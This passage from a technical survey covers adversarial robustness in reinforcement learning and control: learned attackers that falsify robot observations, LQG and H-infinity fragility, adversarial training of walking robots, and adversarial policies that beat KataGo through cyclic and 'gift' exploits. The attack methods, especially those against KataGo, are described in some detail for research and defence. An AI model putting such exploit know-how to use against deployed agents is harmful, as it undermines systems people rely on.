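The worst attack on a fixed policy is the solution of an MDP, so an attacker can find it by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's network and only has to see what happens when it falsifies observations. Earlier attacks could make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, stop and score 268, while the learned attacker made it run backwards and score −872.

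The same paper trains agents and attackers in alternation and gives the agents a memory. Memory can help because a sequence of observations can reveal where the agent is even when a single observation is false. In a small grid world, an attacker that reported neighbouring squares as the agent's position repeatedly led an agent without memory into a trap. A planner given the attacker's rule found a policy with memory that almost eliminated the attack's effect. That result holds for one fixed attacker, and an adaptive one could change its rule in response.

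The next table shows average scores without attack and under the strongest of six types of attack. The method in the last column combines memory, alternating training and a smoothness penalty.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO with penalty | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
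| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The penalty alone cut the HalfCheetah's ordinary score by about half. The combined method recovered most of that loss and raised the worst score. It also did best under attack on all four robots.

Learning an attack directly becomes impractical when the observation is an image, because the attacker must choose a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues instead train a "director" to choose how the agent's action should change, and an "actor" then calculates an image that produces that change. Simpler attacks are designed to make each action as bad as possible, whereas the director can plan ahead. It may accept actions that look harmless now because they lead to a worse outcome for the agent later.

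For the same reason, a smooth policy is not always safe. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. On that route even a small change in action can be fatal, so the agent should learn to keep its distance. Their method, WocaR, estimates a policy's worst-case value without training an attacker. It uses a Bellman equation that takes the minimum over all actions an attacker could induce at the next state, and then favours actions with a high worst-case value.

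### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Testing an agent against a learned attacker gives only an upper limit on its true worst-case value, because a better attacker may exist. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defences, each against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The attackers differed in their training settings. The settings that worked best against one defence were often ineffective against another, so a defence can look strong because nobody tuned the attack to it.

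In this test, WocaR fell from 5,666 to −89 on HalfCheetah and from 6,403 to 185 on Walker2d. The comparison is somewhat harsh on WocaR, because Andam and colleagues tested each method without the smoothness penalty that WocaR normally includes. Their own method, Advis, reweights ordinary training runs to estimate what the agent would have earned if false observations had made its good actions less likely and its bad ones more likely. Advis had the best worst-case score on all three robots, but its score still fell from 4,781 to 4,111 on HalfCheetah, from 2,600 to 1,569 on Hopper and from 4,627 to 2,155 on Walker2d. It also scored well below several rivals on Hopper and Walker2d without an attack.

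Researchers can also now prove bounds on total reward, which Zhang and colleagues thought in 2020 was impossible for most tasks. The agent adds random noise to every observation before acting, so a small shift by an attacker barely changes the distribution of what the policy receives, which limits the change in total reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend these proofs from average reward to a measure that also penalizes variation between runs. They found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified value, until the agents became too cautious. Their proofs assume a limit on the attacker's total interference over a whole run, whereas the learned attackers above can use their full budget at every step. The proofs also depend on the rewards the policy earns in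 a particular environment, so a change in the dynamics undermines them as it does the αD bound.

Some defences now use diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best of these defences weaken attacks limited in how far they can change an observation, even when the limit is large. This is a reason to study attackers without such a limit. A smoothness penalty offers little protection against them, because the policy would have to act the same way on every observation, and so ignore what it observes.

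*TCRL* (2026) argues that earlier defences for agents with explicit safety constraints often protect the reward without ensuring that the agent keeps to the constraints, especially when the attacks are correlated over time.

Few methods address false observations and altered dynamics together. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adversarial training in which the attacker may act on any part of the MDP, including the observations and the transitions. But the convergence result it cites is for attacks on the transitions, in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

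## A controller facing noise, an opponent and a faulty actuator

In linear-quadratic control, an engineer can calculate the best controller against random noise, the best controller against an opponent, and how much model error each of them tolerates. The next state is a linear function of the current state x, the control u and a disturbance w, and the cost is a weighted sum of squares:

next x = Ax + Bu + w,  cost per step = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

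For an aircraft, x could hold the deviations from the intended speed and pitch, and u the movements of the elevator and throttle. The matrices A and B describe the dynamics, while Q and R weight the penalties on deviations and control effort. The controller minimises the total penalty, whereas the agents in earlier sections maximised reward.

### Two optimal controllers

If the disturbance is random noise with mean zero, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) has the lowest average cost of any controller. It multiplies the current state by fixed gains, so u = −Kx. The gains come from the Riccati equation, which is the form the Bellman equation takes here. Its solution P gives xᵀPx, the future cost that a deviation x will cause. Stronger noise raises the cost but does not change the gains.

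H-infinity control replaces the noise with an opponent. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) defines the disturbance as an adversarial input with bounded energy, where energy is the sum of the input's squares over time. The controller minimises the largest cost that such a disturbance can cause. Doubling the disturbance quadruples both its energy and the cost, so the worst ratio of cost to energy is the same at every scale. Control theorists write a limit on this ratio as γ², where γ is unrelated to the discount factor.

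Designers often fix γ and solve a game in which the controller minimises the total cost and the opponent maximises that cost minus γ² times the energy of its disturbances. A lower γ penalises disturbances less, which leads to a more cautious controller. Below a certain γ, no controller can keep the cost finite.

The same controller also suits a designer who expects only random noise but wants to avoid runs that perform very badly. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this equivalence to learn such controllers from simulated runs, and prove that their method keeps a certain level of robustness throughout learning. Without that robustness, a half-trained controller could destabilise the system it is learning on.

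### Doyle's counterexample

A continuous-time LQR that observes the full state is guaranteed to keep the loop stable if the actuator has at least half its nominal strength, with no upper limit. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) still relies on this guarantee because it holds at every flight condition without a separate check.

Real sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with noise. The standard solution is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter and apply the LQR gains to the estimate. For Gaussian noise, this combination, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, has the lowest possible average cost. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins.

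The proof is an example with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. The loop becomes unstable once the actuator's strength exceeds 1 + 1/(df) times its nominal value, where d grows with the noise acting on the system and f grows with the penalty on deviations. Since d and f have no upper limit, the tolerated error can be arbitrarily small. The instability arises because the filter uses the nominal model to predict the effect of each command. If the actuator is stronger than in the model, the filter estimates the state incorrectly and the controller acts on that estimate.

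In the discrete-time version that Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) study in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal loop is stable only if the actuator has between 98.02 and 100.07 per cent of its nominal strength. A simple policy search, a form of reinforcement learning, found a controller that performed about 8 per cent worse than the optimum on the control objective and was still stable only between 96.33 and 101.09 per cent.

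In this example, training with more random disturbance further narrows the tolerated range. Noise comes from outside the loop and does not depend on the commands, whereas an actuator error grows with every command. Randomly scaling the control up or down by as much as 40 per cent during training widens the range but raises the ordinary cost.

The same distinction applies to a newer kind of guarantee, which covers mistakes about the noise but not about A or B. Taşkesen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, let an adversary choose the noise distributions from a set around a nominal one. The best controller is still linear, and the adversary's best choice is Gaussian noise with a larger variance. Doyle's example suggests that the tolerance of actuator error could even shrink if the extra variance goes mainly into the noise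 acting on the system.

Fragile systems are also hard to learn. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which one number, σ, sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ falls, the best achievable cost approaches a constant, but the excess cost of a controller learned from N recorded runs grows in proportion to 1/(Nσ^1.5). Making σ a hundred times smaller multiplies the data needed by a thousand. The paper also shows that in discrete time the guarantee fails even when the controller sees the full state. In its example, an actuator that is too strong by a fraction 2√σ is enough to make the loop unstable.

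### Noise and an adversary in one problem

An aircraft meets random gusts even when no one is attacking it. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore split the disturbance into random noise and a push chosen by an adversary. The adversary sees the state, the control and the current noise before it acts, and its average power is limited. The controller minimises the expected cost under the worst pushes the adversary can make.

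The solution is again a fixed gain. For a given γ, a modified Riccati equation yields both the controller and the worst adversary. The designer computes the power that adversary uses and adjusts γ until the power matches the budget. Unlike the ordinary LQR, this controller depends on the strength of the noise, because the noise affects how much an adversary can achieve with its budget.

This protection makes the controller perform worse when there is only noise. Lee and colleagues bound that loss from above and below, and both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴, so mild protection reduces performance very little. The upper bound grows when the control has little influence over some part of the state. The lower bound is high when disturbances can easily move the controlled system. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues,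 2023), the same group adds noisy sensors and finds in simulation that poor control and poor measurement each worsen the other's effect on the trade-off.

They also tested the 2022 controller on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under pure noise, the ordinary LQR did best and the 2022 controller came close. The 2022 controller did best when the average disturbance drifted slowly and when an adversary was present. These simulations used the same aircraft model for design and testing, so they contained no model error.

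### The scalar case

The smallest example has one state x and one control u, with next x = x + u + w and a cost of x² + u² per step. The controller applies u = −kx, where k is the gain. For noise alone, the Riccati equation is P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which gives P = 1.618 and a best gain of k = P/(1 + P) = 0.618. With this gain, the controller removes about 62 per cent of any deviation at each step.

With an opponent, the future cost of a deviation rises from P to M = P + P²/(γ² − P), because the opponent can push the state further in the same direction. The equations become P = 1 + M/(1 + M) and k = M/(1 + M). For γ² = 4, they give P = 1.758, M = 3.137 and k = 0.758. The hardened controller corrects deviations more strongly.

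Three other quantities follow from k:

- The average cost under noise of variance 1 is (1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²).
- The worst disturbance is a constant push. Under a push of 1, the state settles at 1/k, where the control exactly cancels the push, so the cost per step is 1 + 1/k².
- If the actuator has m times its nominal strength, each deviation is multiplied by 1 − mk. The loop is stable as long as m is positive and below 2/k.

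| | Noise only | Hardened, γ² = 4 | Limit, γ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain k | 0.618 | 0.758 | 1 |
| Average cost under noise | 1.618 | 1.673 | 2 |
| Worst-case energy amplification | 3.62 | 2.74 | 2 |
| Largest stable actuator strength | 3.24 | 2.64 | 2 |

The controller with γ² = 4 reduces the opponent's leverage by 24 per cent but raises the cost under noise by 3.4 per cent. At γ² = 8, the cost would rise by only 0.7 per cent. Hardening also makes the loop less tolerant of a strong actuator. With an actuator three times as strong as nominal, the ordinary controller overshoots but still settles, because the deviation changes sign and shrinks to 85 per cent of its size at each step. With the hardened controller, the deviation also changes sign but grows by 27 per cent per step.

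This loss depends on the controller acting in discrete steps. In the continuous-time version, the control would shrink as the state approached zero, and both controllers would be stable with any positive actuator strength.

Noise and an adversary together cause more loss than the sum of their separate effects, as in the river crossing. When the noise has variance 1, γ² = 4 is the right choice for an adversary with an average power of about 0.76. With the ordinary controller, the loss per step is 1.62 from noise alone and 2.73 from this adversary alone, a total of 4.35. When both are present, the loss is 6.49, because the adversary sees each random push and adds to it. The hardened controller lowers this to 6.16.

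Hardening also makes the best gain depend more on the task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, treat the matrix Q as the task and prove that, in many cases, the best controller changes faster with Q when it must be H-infinity robust. They argue that this makes robust behaviour harder to transfer from training tasks to new ones. In the scalar case, raising the penalty on deviations slightly above 1 changes the hardened gain about a third faster than the ordinary one.

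### The small-gain argument

H-infinity designers can answer the complaint about actuators by treating any model error as a box that takes in the state and control and returns an extra disturbance. That disturbance changes the state and control, which feed back into the box. If the control loop amplifies signals by less than γ and the box by at most 1/γ, the signal shrinks on each trip around and the system stays stable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) uses this result, called the small-gain theorem, to account for differences between a simulator and the real system.

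The amplification here is a ratio of signal sizes, so it is the square root of the energy ratio in the table. The ordinary controller tolerates any model error smaller than 1/√3.62, or about 0.53. By this measure, hardening the controller against the opponent makes it more tolerant of model error, raising the limit to 1/√2.74, or about 0.60.

Both results are correct because they concern different sets of errors. The small-gain figure covers every error of a given size, so it depends on the most harmful one. For the ordinary controller, the most harmful error combines a state that grows by 45 per cent per step if left alone with an actuator 28 per cent weaker than nominal. Under this error the ordinary loop never settles, but with the hardened gain deviations shrink by 10 per cent per step. A higher gain helps when the system is less stable and the actuator weaker than expected, but does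 harm when the actuator is too strong.

An actuator of strength m counts as an error of size |m − 1|. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for strengths between 0.47 and 1.53 with the ordinary controller, and between 0.40 and 1.60 with the hardened one. The true ranges are much wider, from 0 to 3.24 and from 0 to 2.64 respectively. Hardening thus widened the guaranteed range but narrowed the true one. A designer who doesn't know what form the error will take has good reason to prefer the hardened controller, but one who knows that only the actuator is in doubt should calculate the stable range for actuator errors specifically.

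Stability is only a minimum requirement, because an opponent may be present while the actuator is faulty. The next table gives the worst-case energy amplification, including the penalty on the commanded control.

| Actuator strength | Ordinary controller | Hardened controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 64.9 | unstable |

The hardened controller loses its advantage against the opponent once the actuator is about 41 per cent too strong, which is well below the strength that makes the loop unstable. A test with the nominal actuator would not reveal this loss.

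A joint guarantee is easy to calculate for a problem this small. If the actuator's strength is constant and between a and b, the fixed gain with the lowest worst-case amplification is 2/(a + b). For strengths from 0.5 to 2, the best gain is 0.8, which is higher than even the hardened controller's, and the amplification is at most 10.3. For strengths from 1 to 2.5, the best gain is 0.571, which is lower than even the ordinary controller's, and the amplification is at most 4.1. Over that second range, the amplification reaches 6.7 with the ordinary controller and 145 with the hardened one. Protection against an opponent alone raises the gain, but protection against actuator error as well can require lowering it.

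### Random parameters and an opponent together

For larger systems, Gravell, Ganapathy and Summers (2020) combine the two kinds of protection in *Policy Iteration for Linear Quadratic Games with Stochastic Parameters*. The entries of A and B vary randomly from step to step to represent uncertainty about the parameters, much as domain randomisation does in machine learning. An opponent adds a disturbance to represent whatever the model leaves out. Policy iteration solves the game by alternately evaluating the current pair of strategies and improving both.

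Gravell and colleagues used a test system of two masses joined by a spring. Another spring pushes the first mass away from its resting point, so the system is unstable without control. They designed controllers on a nominal model that leaves out the second mass, underestimates the repulsion (0.7 instead of 1.0) and overestimates the actuator's strength (1.2 instead of 1.0), then applied the controllers to the true system. The growth factor in the table is the number by which a deviation is multiplied at each step in the long run, so a system is stable if the factor is below 1.

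| Design | Growth factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.031 | infinite |
| Random parameters only | 1.021 | infinite |
| Opponent only | 1.018 | infinite |
| Both | 0.994 | 31,074 |
| Full knowledge of the true system | 0.965 | 3,019 |

Only the combined design stabilised the true system, and it did so by a small margin. Its slowest deviations take about 115 steps to halve, compared with about 20 for the controller designed with full knowledge, and its cost is ten times as high.

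Gravell and colleagues kept the amount of random variation and the opponent's penalty the same throughout, which favours the combined design because it guards against both noise and an opponent, while each rival guards against only one. The combined design's gain on the first mass's position was 2.3, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the rivals. A rival might have reached a high enough gain if it had been designed for more random variation or a stronger opponent.

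The test also favoured higher gains because the true system was less stable than the model and its actuator was weaker, and a higher gain corrects both errors. A stronger actuator would have favoured the lower gains. With the published gains, and ignoring the second mass, the combined design becomes unstable once the actuator's strength exceeds about 2.3, while the design with no protection remains stable up to about 3.1.

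## Robots and Go programs trained against an opponent

A walking robot's feet strike the ground and slip, which makes its dynamics far from linear. No equation gives the best controller for such a robot, so engineers usually train its policy in a simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) added the opponent from H-infinity control to this training. One learner practises walking while a second pushes the robot to make it fail. The method, RARL for short, is meant to produce a policy that still works when the real robot is heavier than the simulated one or the floor is more slippery.

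### Pushes in place of model errors

An error in mass or friction has the same effect as a force that the simulator left out. Suppose a robot's motors exert a force F on a body whose mass is m in the simulator and M in reality. The real body accelerates at F/M. The simulated body does the same if an extra force d acts on it, where

F + d = mF/M, so d = (m/M − 1)F

If the real body is 50 per cent heavier, d is −F/3, a force opposing the motors with a third of their strength. If it has half the mass, d equals F. Friction works similarly. A body of 3.5 kilograms presses on level ground with about 34 newtons, so lowering the friction coefficient by 0.3 removes about 10 newtons of grip.

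A designer could instead vary the simulator's parameters directly, as in domain randomisation. Pinto and colleagues object that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from the real world, whereas a single opponent that pushes on the robot can imitate many differences at once.

The opponent can push only at chosen points and with limited force. It pushes the Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, and the HalfCheetah's torso and feet. Its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training then alternates:

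1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The trainer freezes the opponent's policy, runs the simulation with both learners acting, and adjusts the robot's policy to raise its reward.
3. The trainer freezes the robot's policy, runs the simulation again, and adjusts the opponent's policy to lower that reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 100 rounds on a simple pendulum and 500 on the other robots.

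The opponent has to keep learning, because a robot that always met the same pushes could learn to handle only those. The limit on the opponent's force determines how hard the training is. If the limit is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the robot never succeeds and has nothing to learn from.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no opponent, all at the standard mass and friction. When they changed the torso's mass, the friction or both, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward, while the RARL policies did better for most combinations. RARL also earned a higher average reward on four of the five robots at the standard mass and friction, and its results varied less between runs.

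The learned pushes made physical sense. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the opponent pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep it from falling. While the Hopper was on the ground, the opponent lifted the Hopper's foot slightly, which reduced friction as a slippery floor would, although nobody had programmed that effect.

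### Do the pushes cover the errors that matter?

RARL assumes that the opponent's forces are strong enough, and act in the right places, to imitate the model errors that matter when the robot is used. An opponent with half the motors' force cannot imitate a body with half the expected mass, because that would take a push as strong as the motors. No push can imitate a forged sensor reading, because the robot and the opponent both see the true state.

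The tests on Hopper and Walker2d went somewhat beyond this assumption. The opponents pushed only the feet during training, but Pinto and colleagues tested the policies with different torso masses, an effect that pushing a foot can only partly imitate. The policies still did better than ordinary ones on average across the masses tested, which is encouraging but guarantees nothing about other masses.

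Training against an opponent may not prepare the agent for an error, even one the opponent could imitate, because the opponent will apply its force wherever that does the most damage. In the scalar example of linear control, making the controller more robust to pushes made it less tolerant of a strong actuator.

Robust Q-learning outperformed RARL on Wang and Zou's taxi task, even though RARL's opponent could produce every disturbance in the test. Robust Q-learning calculates the worst next state at each update, whereas RARL has to learn it by trial and error. RARL's results also varied more between runs.

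Missing coverage cannot explain this gap, so the alternating training probably caused it. However, the test favoured robust Q-learning, which was designed for exactly this disturbance. Robust Q-learning also needs a table of all states, which a walking robot does not have.

### When alternating training fails

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), showed that alternating training can fail even with a single state variable. Their example has a control u and a push w:

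next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,  cost per step = x² + u² − 2.07w²

As in H-infinity control, the last term charges the opponent for its effort.

Suppose training starts with a controller that shrinks each deviation to 63 per cent of its size per step, which is stable without an opponent. The opponent trains first. If its push adds back 37 per cent of the deviation, deviations no longer shrink. For every unit of squared deviation, the opponent then gains 22.2 and loses only 12.6 to the penalty on its effort, so it can raise the total cost without limit, and the system becomes unstable before the agent's first update.

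A stronger starting controller avoids this but can fail one step later. It overshoots, leaving a deviation of 27 per cent with the opposite sign. The opponent's best reply now has a finite cost and raises the 27 per cent to 65. The trainer then freezes the opponent and updates the agent. Because the frozen opponent pushes in proportion to the deviation, its effort reduces the agent's total cost by 13.6 per unit of squared deviation. The agent's own cost starts at 44.6 but falls below 13.6 as the control weakens. From then on, letting deviations last lowers the agent's total cost, so the agent keeps weakening the control until the system is unstable.

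RARL for robots limits the opponent's force and does not penalise effort, so this second failure does not directly apply. The first failure is closer to what happens with robots. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, warn that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful opponent is easier to learn than a stable controller. An opponent that is too strong can even make the final policy less robust.

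For the linear case, Zhang and colleagues give a procedure that starts from a controller already stable against the worst opponent. Before each small update of the agent, the opponent trains until it reaches its best reply. They prove that the system stays stable throughout and that the controller converges to the best one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N updates.

To find a suitable starting controller, they first reduce its worst-case amplification of disturbances until it is below 1 on their scale. The two starting controllers above have amplifications of 1.33 and 0.95. The second meets this condition and failed only because each side trained for too long against a frozen opponent.

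### Remedies for unstable training

Researchers working with simulated robots have looked for remedies that need no such starting condition. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how each learner estimates the value of its actions. The usual method relies on a critic, a neural network that predicts future reward, but its predictions swing widely as the opponent changes. UACER trains several critics in parallel and averages their predictions. Early in training, it also adds a bonus where the critics disagree to encourage the learner to explore. The bonus then fades.

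Wu and colleagues tested the trained robots with changed mass and friction, and UACER did better than the other methods. They also froze each finished policy and trained a new opponent against it. The table gives the average reward under that attack. QARL is an earlier method in which the opponent acts partly at random at first and gradually becomes more effective.

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
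|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 107 | 111 | 335 |
| Walker | 258 | 254 | 342 |
| Hopper | 14 | 9 | 97 |
| Cheetah | 268 | 293 | 313 |

On Cheetah, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and training was less steady than with several rival methods. The table also lacks a policy trained without an opponent, so it cannot show how much adversarial training helps. Wu and colleagues changed the robot and the opponent in separate tests, so their results don't show how a heavier robot would perform under attack.

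*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits the opponent instead. In its example of a narrow bridge, no agent can cross if the attacker can fully disrupt it there, and further training is useless. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one. Otherwise, attacks on the bridge must be weak enough to leave a way across.

The method therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. Suppose the best policy gets a reward of 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack. With α set to 0.6, the attack must be weak enough that a policy adapted to it can still get at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The value of α also determines when a detour is worthwhile. At 0.6, the agent gives up 10 points of normal reward only if this improves its worst case by roughly 15 or more. If the worst attack could destroy all reward everywhere, no detour would improve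 the worst case, and the agent would learn to recover from disturbances but not to avoid dangerous places.

In experiments on HalfCheetah, agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly near that strength. Training with random strengths made agents robust to a wider range, and the reward-preserving method with α at 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. These experiments used only false observations, so it is still unknown whether the method helps against pushes or changed friction.

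### How a weak player beats KataGo

All these robots trained against opponents whose means of attack were known. Games are a harder test, because a new opponent may play in a way that no earlier one did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. They capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the attacks described here, learned mostly by playing against itself. In theory, idealised versions of such self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

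Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. These attackers could make only legal moves. During training, they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. They played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from their own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training began with older and weaker versions of KataGo, because an untrained attacker would learn little from losing every game to the strongest version.

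The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hand-written rule against early passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

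Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, as an amateur would, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

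This cyclic attack won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. More search helped but did not remove the weakness. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

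### An attacker that produces the distribution shift

The attack on KataGo changed only the other player's policy, and therefore the positions that KataGo had to evaluate. The rules of Go are known exactly and KataGo always received the true board, so the attack involved no model error or false observations.

Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position arises, and such positions arise in one of every 10,000 ordinary games. The flaw lowers the program's success rate by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to show up in normal testing, and self-play gives the program few chances to correct it. But an attacker that can bring about such a position in 97 of 100 games will win those 97 games.

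The attacker deliberately causes a distribution shift. RARL uses the same principle in training by having an opponent push the robot, but this reveals only the weaknesses that the opponent learns to exploit.

### Training KataGo against its attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker, even when it examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used the cyclic attack, but its ring of stones had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

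In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, published at the AAAI conference in 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, another type of neural network, in case the convolutional design was causing the misjudgement.

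| Defender | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
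| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack leads KataGo, without using a ring, to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from taking one back. The transformer's compute figure is high because its training was short. Even the original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it, so the convolutional design is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, but they did not test a program trained in another way.

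After nine rounds, the defender beat every attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. But the ninth-round attacker, which trained last, beat the defender in 90 per cent of games with 26 per cent of the defender's compute. It won that often when the defender searched relatively little, and its win rate fell to 59 and then 42 per cent as the defender searched more. Because this attacker came from the same chain of training as the earlier ones, the separately trained attacker is a better test of whether the defence extends to unfamiliar attackers. That attacker won most games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but almost none at 4,096, so the training did protect the defender when combined with search.

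The percentages somewhat understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defence, because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's original training, about 21,700 days on one graphics processor. The nine rounds added about 6,600 days, most of it for training attackers. The ninth-round attacker took 7,300 days in total, slightly more than the added defence, and the separately trained attacker took 1,400, about a fifth of the added defence.

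The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original network won 66 per cent of games against its hardened successor. In principle, this trade-off is avoidable in Go, because perfect play would be both strong and safe.

The versions of the cyclic attack look much alike to a human and are equally easy for a human to stop. The defenders learned to handle the versions they had trained against but not the general idea that a ring can be captured. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still enable defenders to stop new versions. In the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them.

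Methods that find an agent's failures with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is in use. All the attackers above trained against frozen copies of their opponents, and an exploit might stop working if the defender changed in response. But an attacker can practise in private against its own copy of an open-source program, and the defender would then have nothing to learn from until the first real game.

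## Image classifiers hardened against attack and moved to new surroundings

Adversarial training made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. In image classifiers, training to resist malicious pixel changes can reduce reliability in surroundings that differ from those in the training photographs. Many agents act on a classifier's output, as when a car brakes because its camera software has labelled a shape as a pedestrian.

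Adversarial training limits how much an attack may change each image, and the result depends on how the trainer measures that change. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount. An ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the more pixels the attacker changes, the less they can change each one on average.

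### Core and spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features, which accompany the label in the training data but don't determine it. In a picture of a duck, the water behind the duck is a spurious feature, while the duck's shape is a core feature because it determines the label. Earlier work had tended to explain vulnerability to attack by the use of spurious features.

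Suppose, for example, that a linear model predicts a target number from one core and one spurious feature, and both features equal the target throughout training. Weights of (1, 0) use only the core feature, while weights of (0.5, 0.5) average the two. Both sets of weights predict perfectly, so ordinary training gives no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose an attacker can change the features by a total ℓ2 size of ε. The best attack on the core-only weights puts the whole change on the core feature, which moves the prediction by ε and gives a squared error of ε². The best attack on the averaging weights changes each feature by 0.71ε, which moves the prediction by only 0.71ε and gives a squared error of ε²/2. Adversarial training therefore favours averaging.

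When the spurious feature reverses its sign in new surroundings, the core-only weights still predict correctly, but the averaging weights add half the target to minus half the target, so they always output zero.

| Weights | Error in training | Error under ℓ2 attack | Error under ℓ∞ attack | Output after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | ε² | ε² | the target |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | ε²/2 | ε² | 0 |

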